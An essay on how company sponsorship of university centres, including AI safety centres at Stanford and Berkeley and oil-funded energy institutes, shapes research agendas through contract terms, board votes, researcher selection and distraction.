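# Company-Sponsored University Centres and the Direction of AI Safety Research

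## What a company-sponsored university centre is

A company-sponsored university centre is a named university research unit that depends on one or more companies for a large part of its budget. Professors direct it, and doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers do much of the daily work. Tobacco and energy companies paid for university research of this kind long before artificial intelligence (AI) companies did. The sponsor often sells the product whose risks the researchers study, which causes most of the dispute over such centres.

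AI safety researchers look for ways to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether the systems malfunction, are misused or pursue something other than what people intended. Work on the last of these problems is called alignment. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026), a brochure for prospective corporate members, describes a field that ranges from self-driving cars, surgical robots and power grids to large language models, and from mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour to law and policy. No single budget covers all of that, so whoever allocates the money influences which dangers get attention first.

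Companies and universities both have reasons to want a joint centre. Stanford's centre tells prospective members that they can recruit from more than 30 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, that its work supports compliance with new AI regulation, and that an association with it "signals your organization's commitment to responsible AI". The university gets money, practical problems to work on and jobs for its graduates. In AI, it may also want resources held mainly by companies, especially access to their models and the computing power to run experiments on them.

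### The forms of support

Companies fund universities in six main ways. The terms differ on who picks the topics, who may publish and how the funding can end.

An unrestricted gift gives the university the most control. The University-Industry Demonstration Partnership (UIDP) publishes common positions for company and university negotiators. Under UIDP's *Contract Accord 11* (2020), a donor gets no statement of work, no preview of papers, no patent rights and no way to recover unspent money. The donor may still name a field, a laboratory or a particular researcher, so a company can choose which professor gets the money even though it cannot direct how the professor uses it. The company has no obligation to give again, and under the University of California's *Classification of Gifts and Sponsored Awards* (2022), a donor may even make a pledge that is not binding until the money arrives.

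A company payment labelled a "gift" may still be a sponsored award. Corporations sometimes use the word while asking for deliverables, and the University of California treats any money that gives the funder intellectual property rights, or control over how results are released, as a sponsored award. Under Harvard University's *Gift vs. Sponsored Award Decision Matrix*, a right to review papers before publication makes the money "likely" a sponsored award. According to UIDP, true gifts make up a small fraction of what companies give universities, because companies usually want conditions or something in return.

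Those conditions go in a sponsored research agreement, under which the company pays only for a defined piece of work. The oil company BP's institute at Berkeley was based on a contract of this kind. Researchers normally keep the right to publish, after a delay. Under Carnegie Mellon University's *Terms Sheet*, the sponsor has 30 days to check a paper for confidential information or patentable inventions, and can delay publication for up to 60 more days while the university files patents. Student theses are exempt. Company vetoes over papers are rarer. According to UIDP's *Contract Accord 3* (2020), some universities accept them in special circumstances and others refuse outright. Companies can, however, insist on removing their own confidential information, which is a larger concession when the research is about the company's own product.

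Either party can end a Carnegie Mellon agreement on 60 days' notice, provided the company pays for completed work and for commitments the university cannot cancel. The terms have changed little in forty years. The National Academies' *Research Agreement*, a model contract from the 1980s, set the notice at 90 days. It let the sponsor stop paying for fellowships by the end of the academic year following termination, so a doctoral student could lose funding before finishing.

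In an affiliates programme, several companies pay yearly fees to the same centre. UIDP (2017) separates programmes that mainly offer contact with academics from those that put most of the fees into a common research fund, often with an industry board that advises on projects. Stanford has detailed rules for both kinds. Under Stanford University's *Establishment of Industrial Affiliates and Related Membership-Supported Programs* (1982, last revised 2019), members may suggest research but faculty select the topics, and results go to both members and the public. Members get no special patent rights and cannot commission reports. Stanford University's *Guidelines* also bar a company from directing its fee to a particular professor. A member that pays extra may ask that the extra money support a named professor's work, but the programme's director decides. Companies renew their membership each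 year and can leave by not renewing.

Some memberships offer much more. A company in the *Founding Members Program* of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) pays $5 million a year for three years. In return, it gets the use of an annual fund of $1.155 million, or 23 per cent of its yearly fee, for research and other activities "aligned with our members' AI and ML priorities".

An endowed chair is harder to take back. The donor gives a capital sum, and the university spends the income on a professor's post or research. DeepMind, Google's London-based AI company, paid for a chair of machine learning at Cambridge, but the university ran the search and promised the holder "full academic freedom" within the field. According to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge appoints first DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning*, the post went to Neil Lawrence, who came from Amazon. The donor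 influences topics mostly by choosing the field at the start. Under UC San Diego's *Endowed Chairs and Professorships* (2020), reviewers ask whether a proposed chair's research focus is too narrow, a faculty committee vets the candidates, and the university needs the donor's approval to close the chair. But a $1 million endowment there yields only about $40,000 a year at first, which would hardly be enough to run a centre.

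Some companies fund researchers through an intermediary foundation, which calls for proposals, makes the grants and sets the publication terms. In 2017 the cigarette maker Philip Morris International pledged about $80 million a year for 12 years to the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The company was the foundation's only contributor, according to Meyer (2017) in *Philip Morris Pledges Almost $1 Billion to Anti-Smoking Fight*. The foundation drew up its own research agenda. But its governing documents made the money depend on work towards goals that matched the company's, according to *Where There’s Smoke, There’s Fire*, a study of press coverage of the foundation.

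Universities disagreed over whether this was tobacco money. The deans of 17 schools of public health in the United States and Canada treated it as such and declined to collaborate, according to *Heated tobacco products*. In Britain, *Conflicted and confused?* found that university bans on tobacco funding often left this unresolved. Philip Morris International ended the twelve-year agreement after six years, in October 2023, with a final payment of $140 million, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Global Action to End Smoking*.

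In-kind support replaces cash with something the company makes. In AI safety this often means credits that pay for use of the company's models. Through OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program*, a researcher can receive up to $1,000 of credits, which expire after a year. OpenAI publishes a list of topics that interest it, among them alignment, misuse and interpretability (the study of how models work inside). It then checks whether each proposal fits its own research priorities, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a similar sum for safety topics that it considers "high priority", on the terms in Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*

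Researchers write their own papers, though OpenAI asks applicants to read its publication policy first. Access is the weak point, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic exempts recipients from its usage policy, and researchers who provoke a model into misbehaving to find its faults can be flagged as if they meant harm. OpenAI lets researchers appeal a suspension. Anthropic may exempt those who already collaborate closely with one of its employees, but this favours insiders in work where an outsider's view is most useful.

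### One payer or many

Judging how much a centre depends on any one sponsor requires knowing that sponsor's share of the budget, not just the form of its support. Single-company sponsorship means that one company supplies all or most of a centre's money, in whatever form.

Two centres with equal budgets might each get 90 per cent of their money from companies, one from a single company and the other from nine companies that each pay 10 per cent of the budget. If every company independently has a one-in-ten chance of leaving in a given year, both centres lose an average of 9 per cent of their budget a year. The centre with one sponsor has a one-in-ten chance each year of losing 90 per cent of its budget. The centre with nine has a 61 per cent chance of losing at least one sponsor, which its director can plan for, but less than one chance in a thousand of losing half its budget or more.

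These funding shares can also affect the choice of topics. A project that irritates one sponsor puts 90 per cent of the first centre's budget at risk, compared with 10 per cent of the second's. A director can recognise this risk without instruction from the company.

The assumption of independence is optimistic, though, because nine companies in one industry may all cut spending in the same downturn or dislike the same finding. Having nine sponsors protects a centre much better against one company's displeasure than against an interest that all nine share.

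Both patterns can exist in one laboratory. The Stanford AI Lab has an affiliates programme, whose members include Google, Accenture and McKinsey, and a SAIL-Toyota Center for AI Research, which works on safer driving, self-driving cars and robots.

### Two borderline cases

The Stanford Center for AI Safety, which is separate from the similarly named San Francisco non-profit, sells three levels of annual membership. A Supporter pays $50,000 for event invitations, a discount on some courses and display of its logo. An Associate pays $150,000 and also gets access to potential recruits and engagement with one research theme. A Strategic member pays $300,000 for engagement with two themes, contact with several research groups and support for named research or a named scholar. Members at the two higher levels can send a visiting scholar for another $75,000, according to the Stanford center's *Industry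 Affiliates Program*.

The brochure's first reason to join is "direct influence on research direction". Strategic members work with faculty to define flagship projects around the members' own safety problems. This is in tension with the university's rule that faculty choose the topics. *Affiliates Program*, an older set of terms from the Stanford Center for AI Safety, contained both ideas. Members paying $300,000 could "help define the research agenda" and join the board of advisors, while faculty remained free to pursue topics and methods of their choice. The two ideas are partly compatible, because a member cannot order a project. But a professor choosing between two good projects will know which one a member asked for, and the promise to make all results open does not prevent that from influencing the choice.

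The centre's budget appears to be spread across many funders. The brochure lists two core members, the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics and the consultancy Accenture, and one associate member, NRI. It also lists two public sponsors, the National Science Foundation and the US military research agency DARPA, and a further group that includes Ford, Siemens, IBM and two philanthropic funders. None of the companies is a frontier AI company, meaning one that trains the most capable general models. If the three members pay the current list prices, their fees total $750,000 a year, and neither core member supplies more than 40 per cent of that.

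Stanford's rules alone would not guarantee that spread. They require at least two corporate members, but a programme with one Strategic member and one Supporter would comply even though one company paid 86 per cent of the fees.

By contrast, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI had one dominant funder, which had nothing to sell. Stuart Russell, co-author of a widely used AI textbook, launched the centre in August 2016 to study how machines can learn what people want. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, which *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) described as the centre's primary funding. Russell's group also had about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $280,000 from DARPA, most of it already committed or soon to be. Counting half the Leverhulme money and all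 of the rest, Open Philanthropy supplied about 80 per cent of the total.

The grant's share of the centre's budget depended on how fast the centre grew. Spread evenly, the grant came to $1.1 million a year. That was 56 to 74 per cent of the $1.5 million to $2 million Russell expected to spend in the first year, and 16 per cent of the budget of about $7 million he hoped to have later.

The Berkeley centre depended on Open Philanthropy at the start. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money, and it knew of no other likely source on that scale. It backed Russell partly for his focus on "the specific risks we are most focused on", so it had little need to tell the centre what to study. A company can select researchers in the same way. But Open Philanthropy had no product whose sales might suffer from the results, which makes the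 centre a useful comparison. If a pattern appears both there and at company-funded centres, it may come from reliance on one funder rather than from commercial interests.

### Four separate questions

Arguments about sponsored centres often fail to distinguish between what a centre studies, what it finds, what it publishes and what survives after the sponsor leaves. Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, a researcher can honestly answer a question that the sponsor picked because it was harmless, and no check for bias in the findings would reveal the sponsor's influence.

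A sponsor can also leave researchers free to publish while controlling which topics they study. Philip Morris once set up a grant programme for research that might help it design less harmful cigarettes. The company used peer review and left publication to the researchers, but kept "final approval" over which projects it funded. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* recounts that Kern Wildenthal, then president of the University of Texas Southwestern at Dallas, stopped a pathologist there from applying and objected that the company controlled the programme.

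A centre's survival depends more on how much funding it has, and for how long, than on whether its research is honest. Cambridge's chair can continue even if DeepMind loses interest in it. A sponsored project at Carnegie Mellon can lose its funding in 60 days, even if every paper it produced was sound and public.

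## Control over projects written into the contract

A company that wants a say in a university centre's research agenda can openly ask for one in the sponsored research agreement. The agreement sets a general subject, such as biofuels, and professors then propose projects within it. Universities usually let academics choose among the proposals through peer review, in which experts with no stake in the outcome judge each proposal on its scientific merit. A contract can instead give the sponsor seats on the board that makes the final decision. If the board decides by simple majority, a sponsor with a minority of the seats can argue against a project but cannot block it alone. With half the seats it can block any project, and with a majority it can choose projects over the academics' objections.

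Rights to inventions influence the agenda less directly. A company with first claim on any patent gains more from a project likely to yield a product than from one that compares the social costs of rival fuels. If the company also votes on projects, it has a reason to prefer those that could lead to a patent.

Berkeley had tried a mild form of sponsor control before its agreement with BP. Under a five-year, $25 million agreement that expired in 2003, the Swiss drug company Novartis held two of the five seats on the committee that distributed research money in one biology department. It also had first right to license about a third of the department's discoveries. Outside reviewers from Michigan State University saw "little rationale for repeating the approach", according to *Big Oil U* (Goozner and Gable, 2008), a survey of nine energy programmes for a consumer advocacy group. The academics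 on that committee could outvote Novartis, whereas academics could not outvote the sponsor under several later energy contracts.

### Ten energy contracts

*Big Oil Goes to College* (Washburn, 2010) examined ten contracts under which energy companies paid American universities for research. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, commissioned the study. Washburn obtained most of the contracts through public-records requests to state universities, some of which resisted. Texas A&M released its contract with Chevron only after the state's attorney general ruled that it had to. Stanford, a private university with no duty to disclose, had published its own.

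Jeremiah Miller, a lawyer, read each contract against 17 questions, and Sean O'Connor, a law professor at the University of Washington, reviewed the analysis. The questions came from the recommendations of a Cornell University faculty committee, which held that a sponsor should not have equal or greater representation on a governing body. A board split equally between company and university therefore fails Washburn's test. The ten contracts are not a random sample. Washburn had identified more than 55 large agreements, and private universities seldom release theirs.

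The preface gives the companies' total funding as $883 million, but the main text gives $833 million. The amounts listed for the ten contracts add up to $833.4 million, so the higher figure is probably a typing error. Even the lower figure overstates what companies paid for academic work, because it includes $2.7 million that the state of Arizona and its university put into a project with BP, and $150 million that BP planned to spend in its own closed laboratories on university premises. Two contracts, BP's at Berkeley and a four-company agreement at Stanford, account for 87 per cent of the total.

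Washburn concluded that in nine of the ten contracts the university lacked majority control of the governing body, and that in four of those nine the sponsors had full control. Eight contracts let sponsors control the evaluation and selection of proposals. None required independent peer review. The exception on governance was Arizona State University, whose contract with BP named the projects in advance and created no governing body. Professors there had designed the research and then persuaded BP and the state to pay for it.

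Four of the eight contracts gave both the company and the university a veto over projects, so "full control", the phrase Washburn used for all eight, is too strong for those four. They were Chevron's contracts with the University of California at Davis, the Colorado School of Mines, Georgia Tech and Texas A&M, and all of them provided for the company and the university to choose projects by agreement. Washburn plausibly inferred that Chevron would dominate, because it paid the bills and because most of these contracts did not specify the committee's membership or voting rules.

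A less dramatic finding from the same analysis has better support. Washburn found that the sponsor had to approve the final awards in all nine contracts that left projects to be chosen later. These include BP's contract at Berkeley, which is not among the eight because professors dominated the first stage of selection there.

The Colorado School of Mines had the most explicit terms. Two members from Chevron and two from the school had to agree unanimously, and Chevron alone approved the budgets. An amendment listed criteria for the research portfolio, including the potential to make a difference of $5 million to $50 million a year to Chevron's business. The criteria for individual projects included technical merit and the school's educational mission, but also "strategic business fit".

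Georgia Tech's arrangement was looser. Roger Webb, who ran the programme, told Washburn that Chevron identified areas where existing technology fell short and the university suggested ways to tackle them, so neither side decided alone. But he told Goozner and Gable that Chevron had the final review of every project because "It's their money."

Company money did not always come with such terms. Goozner and Gable found that sponsors had a role in choosing projects at six of the nine universities they surveyed. They found no overt control over the agenda in two older programmes, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon, which were funded by government as well as several companies. Sponsors may have had less reason to ask for control there because the programmes studied climate and energy policy and produced nothing to patent. The mixed funding may also have limited sponsors'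 control, and two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

The publisher's politics call for some caution. The Center for American Progress is a liberal research and advocacy group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Group challenges independence of research contracts*, and it used the study to argue for more federal spending on clean energy. The headline of its press release, *Big Oil Bankrolls Research Bias at California Universities*, goes beyond the evidence, because Washburn analysed contracts and did not test the resulting papers for bias. The release also says oil companies "disregarded peer review", although outside experts were reviewing proposals at both Berkeley and Stanford. The American Association of University Professors' *Big Oil Bankrolls Research at U.S. Universities* repeated the main counts but added no new evidence.

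Berkeley and Stanford both put their contracts online, so anyone could check who had how many votes. In their replies, the universities disputed what the voting rules meant in practice, but not the number of seats.

### BP's institute at Berkeley

BP chose the subject of the Energy Biosciences Institute before any professor wrote a proposal. In 2006 it invited five university groups to compete for $500 million over ten years, mostly for research on turning plants into fuel, with smaller amounts for cleaner processing of fossil fuels, better oil recovery and carbon storage. Berkeley won in February 2007, with the University of Illinois and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal laboratory that Berkeley manages. At least $35 million a year was for open academic research. The other $15 million was for BP's own laboratories, where the company alone decided what to study.

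Washburn called this agenda narrow because it excluded most alternatives to oil other than biofuels. Graham Fleming, Berkeley's vice-chancellor for research, disagreed. The contract did cover the social and economic effects of the new fuels, so it left room for work that might embarrass a company investing in them. Funding for such work depended on two further bodies.

The first was an executive committee, which drafted the yearly plan and called for proposals. Chris Somerville, the institute's director, described its procedure to Washburn. Researchers sent in three-page outlines, and the committee checked that they fell within the institute's subject. It then asked about half of the applicants for full proposals, which outside experts reviewed for technical merit. The committee used those reviews to draw up a list of projects to recommend.

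Professors held most of the seats on this committee. Goozner and Gable counted two BP scientists among its ten members in 2008, and Washburn counted two among 13 in 2010. But the contract did not guarantee this majority, since the director could change the committee's membership with 30 days' notice.

Washburn also found that ten of the 11 academic members in 2010 led projects that the institute funded. Fleming replied that members left the room when the committee discussed their own proposals. This prevents professors from voting on their own proposals, but they still judge their competitors, and the colleagues who judge them may need their votes later. One early member, the energy researcher Dan Kammen, avoided the problem by not applying for BP money while serving. A committee of grant holders may favour the topics its members already work on, whatever BP wants. Its decisions are therefore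 poor evidence of the company's influence, even when they suit the company.

A governance board made the final decision on projects. In Berkeley's original bid, the academic partners held three of the board's five votes, enough to approve a project that BP opposed. After nine months of negotiation, the final contract, signed in November 2007, created a board with eight voting members, four from each side. Approval required a majority of five, so at least one vote had to come from BP. Under the contract, the outcome of a tie "shall be rejection of the project or slate of projects". Even after approval, a BP representative had to sign a separate letter for each project before it received any money.

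Fleming called the even split a compromise to encourage "collaborative decision-making". He maintained that the contract still kept BP from vetoing research decisions, as planned in the original bid, but the voting rule contradicts his claim.

The academics had a matching veto, so they could block a BP project they thought poor. But a deadlock would favour BP, which needed any one project less. A professor could lose the money that pays several students, while BP would lose one project in a programme that Washburn estimated at 0.26 per cent of the company's profits.

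BP also had the first option on an exclusive licence to any discovery from the open laboratories, with up to 180 days to decide. The contract normally capped BP's royalty payments at $100,000 a year for each invention. O'Connor thought the cap mattered little, because few University of California inventions earn that much. A more significant term barred the universities from giving an exclusive licence to any other energy company. They kept the right to use inventions in their own research and to share them with other non-profit institutions.

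The contract was better for the university than most of the others in two respects. BP could not end the agreement in the first three years unless its partners defaulted, and the academic partners could also leave. BP did eventually withdraw. The company did not insist on a veto everywhere, since Princeton researchers allocated the money in a programme that BP funded there.

### Stanford's Global Climate and Energy Project

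Stanford's project began in December 2002 with $225 million from four companies. ExxonMobil promised $100 million, General Electric and Toyota $50 million each, and the oil-services company Schlumberger $25 million. Washburn describes this as an initial commitment for three years, while Goozner and Gable describe it as funding for ten. The project's purpose was fundamental research on technologies that would emit less greenhouse gas.

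Stanford had more influence over the general subject than Berkeley did. The university and all four sponsors had to sign any revision of the project's core description, and together they chose the technologies for each round of grants. The first round covered hydrogen, advanced combustion, underground storage of carbon dioxide and methods for comparing energy technologies.

The project did not fund research on climate change or its effects. This troubled some students and professors, partly because they believed that ExxonMobil had tried to cast doubt on climate science. Sally Benson, the project's director, defended the focus on fundamental research into new technologies as a deliberate choice. She argued that energy technology needed fundamental advances and that the work suited doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. This work may have been an excellent use of the money, but the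 restriction still meant that no applicant could get project funding for a whole class of questions.

Within those limits, the director and staff, all Stanford employees, drew up a budget and a list of research proposals. They sent both to a management committee, which could amend them and whose approval was required. The four sponsors each had one voting seat on the committee, and Stanford's director attended without a vote. The contract provided for peer review only if the committee asked for it, and any reviewers had to be free of conflicts of interest.

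Approval required three of the four sponsors' votes. ExxonMobil supplied 44 per cent of the money but had only one vote, so it needed a second sponsor to block a project, although BP could block one alone at Berkeley. Stanford had no vote with which to oppose a preference that all four sponsors shared, whereas Berkeley and its partners could refuse a project that BP wanted. Stanford's only formal safeguards were its control over the first draft of the list and its signature on the project's general description.

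Stanford and the sponsors renegotiated the contract in 2008. The original had stopped anyone outside the project from licensing its patented inventions for five years unless the sponsors unanimously agreed. The new version removed this restriction, and the management committee later applied the change to earlier research. Other researchers and companies could then use the results more freely. The sponsors kept all four votes, and Stanford gained no formal power over the choice of projects.

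### Whether practice was freer than the text

The universities objected mainly that Washburn had judged the relationships by their contracts alone. Fleming argued that regulations, university policies and academic customs shaped research at Berkeley as much as any contract did. Benson wrote that, after the first awards, Stanford had used independent peer review to select every full-term research programme, and had published the procedure. Charles Hess of UC Davis told the Los Angeles Times that Chevron's money had paid for biofuels research "that would not otherwise have been funded".

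Hess may well have been right, but this does not answer the complaint about control. A company can fund work that would not otherwise have happened and still decide which work that is.

Miller and O'Connor replied to Fleming and Benson that a voluntary practice can end at any time. Stanford's peer review continued only because the sponsors agreed to it. The Berkeley contract also included a standard clause making the document the entire agreement between the parties. Washburn took this to mean that Berkeley's conflict-of-interest rules were not binding under the contract. That argument is weaker, because Berkeley can still enforce its rules against its own professors, whatever it has agreed with BP, although university policy cannot give the academics a fifth vote on the governance board.

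Companies can also have more influence in practice than the contract gives them, as they did at the Colorado Center for Biorefining and Biofuels. Its member companies, originally 27, paid into a common research fund. On Washburn's reading, the written agreement left the choice of projects to a board of academics and other non-profit researchers. Alan Weimer, the centre's director, described a different procedure. Companies scored the proposals, and the board picked some for presentation. Company scientists reviewed these, the companies voted on a list, and the board then made the final decision. Weimer said in 2007 that the companies had gained this role partly so that professors would not rank their own proposals. In 2010 he insisted that the centre was following its agreement, because the board still made the final decision.

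Washburn judged the Colorado fund by this practice and counted it as lacking academic control, although by the contract's text alone it would have passed on both governance and project selection. At Berkeley and Stanford, where the universities said practice was freer than the contract, Washburn went by the contract. Judging by either practice or contract is defensible, but using whichever gives the worse result inflates the totals.

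The replies from Berkeley and Stanford would be more persuasive if they gave figures for how often sponsors had rejected projects the academics recommended. Washburn's reviews of the two contracts record no such case. Even a record with no rejections would be hard to interpret. Suppose a committee can fund ten projects and receives 12 good proposals, two of which the sponsor would veto. A committee that knows the sponsor's views will recommend the other ten, and the board will approve them all. The sponsor never uses its veto, but two projects have lost their chance of funding because of it. If the sponsor had been happy with all 12, the record would still show ten approvals and no rejections, even though the veto had made no difference.

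Rejected outlines would help to tell these situations apart. If independent experts scored every outline, one could check whether proposals unwelcome to the sponsor were rejected more often than others with equal scores. Berkeley's procedure could not produce that evidence because outside experts saw only the proposals that the committee had already let through.

The veto probably mattered little for most projects at the two centres. BP and the professors both wanted better biofuels, and the call for proposals had already excluded most of what BP did not want to fund. The veto would matter for the occasional project where their interests diverged, such as a study of whether fuel crops do more environmental harm than good. Custom protects such a project least, because the sponsor has a strong reason to depart from it.

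The negotiations at Berkeley suggest that the parties took the formal power seriously. BP selected a bid that gave the academics a majority, but nine months later they no longer had it. Fleming called the result a compromise, which implies that BP had asked for more control than the bid offered. BP may have wanted only insurance against a project it could not accept, but even that would be valuable only if it could imagine using the power.

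## How funding shifts an agenda without instructions

BP could block a project at Berkeley because it held half the votes on the governance board. A sponsor with no votes still has three ways to change what a field studies.

In industrial selection, a company funds researchers whose existing methods or views suit it, without asking them to change anything. In industrial distraction, it funds sound research on other causes of a harm, which draws attention away from its own product. Anticipation occurs when researchers guess which work the sponsor will fund again and drop the rest before anyone asks them to.

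One grant can involve all three. A soft-drink company might pick a scientist who already studies exercise (selection) and publicise the finding that inactivity causes obesity (distraction). When the grant is due for renewal, the scientist might shelve a plan to study sugar (anticipation). None of this would appear in the contract. A researcher's record before the first grant helps to distinguish selection from anticipation, because a selected researcher was already doing the same kind of work.

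### Selection in heart medicine

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates selection with a disaster in heart medicine. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress arrhythmias, the irregular heartbeats that trigger most heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard had proposed that suppressing arrhythmias might save lives, but he warned that the drugs could also make arrhythmias worse. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more hopeful and measured whether a drug reduced irregular beats. Their studies took days or weeks, while a survival study took years and cost far more.

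Drug companies looked for partners among researchers like Morganroth and Winkle, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate such drugs. One speaker there called measuring deaths "unreasonably expensive". When Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who kept to the quicker method published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA panels. Eventually, even cardiologists without company funding used the quicker method.

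In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had by then killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. Corruption is a poor explanation for what went wrong. Morganroth recommended the same methods in 1978, before he worked with industry, as he did in 1986, and several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. But the case does not isolate the effect of the money, because the quicker method was also much cheaper and some cardiologists would probably have adopted it without industry funding.

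To check whether selection alone could mislead a field, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 researchers who care only about the truth. The researchers choose between two options, such as giving a drug and withholding it, one of which succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the other 45 per cent. In every round, each researcher tests the option they believe is better, shares the results with colleagues and revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. Their methods differ, so the same drug looks more effective in some researchers' studies than in others.

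A company then funds any researcher whose method makes the drug look more than three percentage points better than it is. Researchers normally run between 50 and 100 trials a round, and the company pays for 20 more, or 100 more in another version. Occasionally a newcomer replaces a researcher and copies the method of someone already in the field. The newcomer is more likely to copy a researcher who runs more trials.

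Company money made the community less likely to settle on the better option, and the effect grew with the amount of money. If all the researchers used equally accurate methods, the company had nobody to select and its money had no effect. Even without company money, differences in method made the community less reliable, so selection worsened an existing weakness.

Adding a public agency that supported every researcher above a threshold of 75 trials increased the bias, because company-funded researchers qualified more easily. The community did much better when the agency ignored trials that the company had paid for.

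Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that the simulated company knows in advance how each researcher's method will perform, which no real company could. They built a version in which the company learns from results as they arrive. The company could still push the field towards the wrong conclusion, and the variety of methods made this easier. Funding researchers at random counteracted the effect. They also doubted that a real agency could ignore company-funded work, because researchers often fail to disclose who funded them. Both sets of simulations show that selection can mislead honest researchers, but not how often it does.

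### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how the effect builds up. Suppose 50 laboratories use method A, which detects a harm in 80 per cent of papers, and 50 use method B, which detects it in 20 per cent. If each laboratory writes two papers a year, the A laboratories publish 80 papers that report harm and the B laboratories publish 20, so half of the year's 200 papers report harm.

A sponsor now pays the B laboratories enough to double their output. They publish 200 papers, 40 of which report harm. Across the field, 120 of 300 papers report harm, so the share falls to 40 per cent.

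Laboratories also close, and new ones replace them. If new laboratories take up each method in proportion to the papers published with it, a third will use A and two-thirds will use B. Once new laboratories have replaced all the old ones, about 33 use A and 67 use B. If the sponsor is still doubling the output of the B laboratories, only a fifth of papers now come from method A, and the share of all papers that report harm falls to 32 per cent, although nobody has changed a view or a result.

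The sponsor's influence on the field can continue after its funding ends. If the sponsor leaves, the share rises to 40 per cent but does not return to 50, because the 67 B laboratories are still there.

A public agency that rewards output would make matters worse here too. In the first year of sponsorship, the B laboratories write four papers each and the A laboratories two. If the agency pays every laboratory with more than three papers to write two more, only the B laboratories qualify, and the share of papers that report harm drops from 40 to 35 per cent.

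The falling share of papers reporting harm would mislead someone who only counted papers. A reviewer who sorted them by method would still find that 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other reported harm, and could ask which method was better. If method A mostly raised false alarms, the sponsor would have improved the literature, whatever its motive.

The arithmetic in this example applies to topics as well as findings. Suppose that the A laboratories study a product's dangers and the B laboratories study its benefits. Doubling B's output cuts the share of papers on dangers from half to a third, although the field still publishes 100 of them a year. That number falls to about 67 only as the field turns over. A sponsor can therefore truthfully say that it has taken nothing from research on dangers and still reduce the amount in the long run.

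### Distraction with sound research

The main case in *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) is Coca-Cola. The company spent heavily on research into exercise and weight, partly through a research group, the Global Energy Balance Network, and publicised similar work it had not funded. Critics worried that good research on exercise would shift the blame for obesity from sugary drinks to inactivity. They did not accuse the scientists of fraud or poor methods.

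Fabbri and colleagues measured this emphasis in projects that food companies sponsored. About 40 per cent of the projects dealt with physical inactivity and 10 per cent with highly processed foods, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. Only Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre run by Mars had disclosed enough detail for analysis, so the figures may not be typical of the industry.

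O'Connor and Freeborn used an example to explain how accurate information can mislead even a perfectly rational person. Someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they have a cold and a 50 per cent chance that the pollen count is high, and then starts sneezing. On O'Connor and Freeborn's figures, the chance of a cold rises to about 65 per cent. It falls again if the person learns that the pollen count is high, because pollen could explain the sneezing. In the same way, people who know that obesity is common, and then read a great deal about inactivity, have less reason to blame sugary drinks. Their reasoning is sound, but the company has influenced which evidence reaches them. If each cause multiplies the other's effect, however, evidence about one is no reason to discount the other.

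Distraction is harder to prove than selection because it depends partly on the sponsor's purpose. In the mid-twentieth century, the sugar industry funded research on dietary fat and heart disease, while egg and dairy groups funded research on sugar and heart disease. Each industry had an interest in blaming the other's product, but both questions were worth studying. Some historians argue that the sugar industry simply supported mainstream scientists who did good work. Telling distraction from ordinary funding usually requires the company's internal documents, or at least a record of how it used the results.

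### Evidence on sponsorship and topics

In 2018 Alice Fabbri and colleagues at the University of Sydney published a review of how companies influence the choice of research topics. It covered 36 studies of industries including drugs, food, tobacco and mining, and 19 of the studies compared topics by source of funding. Companies favoured research on things they could sell, according to the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018). Medical companies funded research on drugs and devices. Food companies funded more research on single nutrients, which they could add to products and advertise, than on whole diets.

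These 19 studies are good evidence of what companies pay for, but weaker evidence that company money changes a field. A drug company that pays for trials nobody else would have funded has added to the agenda, but may not have displaced any other research. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, called it self-evident that industries fund research on their own products.

Seven other studies drew on internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries, which gave better evidence of intent. Companies had promoted topics that supported their policy positions or protected them in court, and had spread those topics through conferences and committees. But companies whose internal documents reach researchers may not be typical.

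The remaining ten studies asked researchers about their experience, and are the closest the review came to evidence on anticipation. Researchers with industry funding tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses. Anticipation could explain this, but so could selection, if companies prefer to fund researchers already moving that way. Researchers' opinions of industry's role also tended to match whether they accepted its money.

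Surveys may miss cases where researchers anticipate what funders want, because researchers do not always notice what influences them. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* makes this point about earlier work on universities and business, which had reached conflicting conclusions on whether commercial ties skew academic agendas. Other cardiologists could have learned from Winkle's cancelled contracts which results put funding at risk, but Holman and Bruner did not report that anyone changed topic as a result.

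A better test would follow researchers from before their first grant until its renewal and compare them with applicants who narrowly missed the same grant. If only the funded group moved away from unwelcome questions, selection could not explain the difference.

### The Council for Tobacco Research

Cigarette companies used distraction decades before Coca-Cola. From the 1950s, Philip Morris and other American firms funded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research. The committee publicised the work of Wilhelm Hueper, a cancer researcher who often testified in court that asbestos, rather than smoking, had caused patients' lung disease. Asbestos does cause lung disease, so research on it was valuable. O'Connor and Freeborn recount that the industry also promoted research on air pollution, coal smoke and even early marriage as possible causes.

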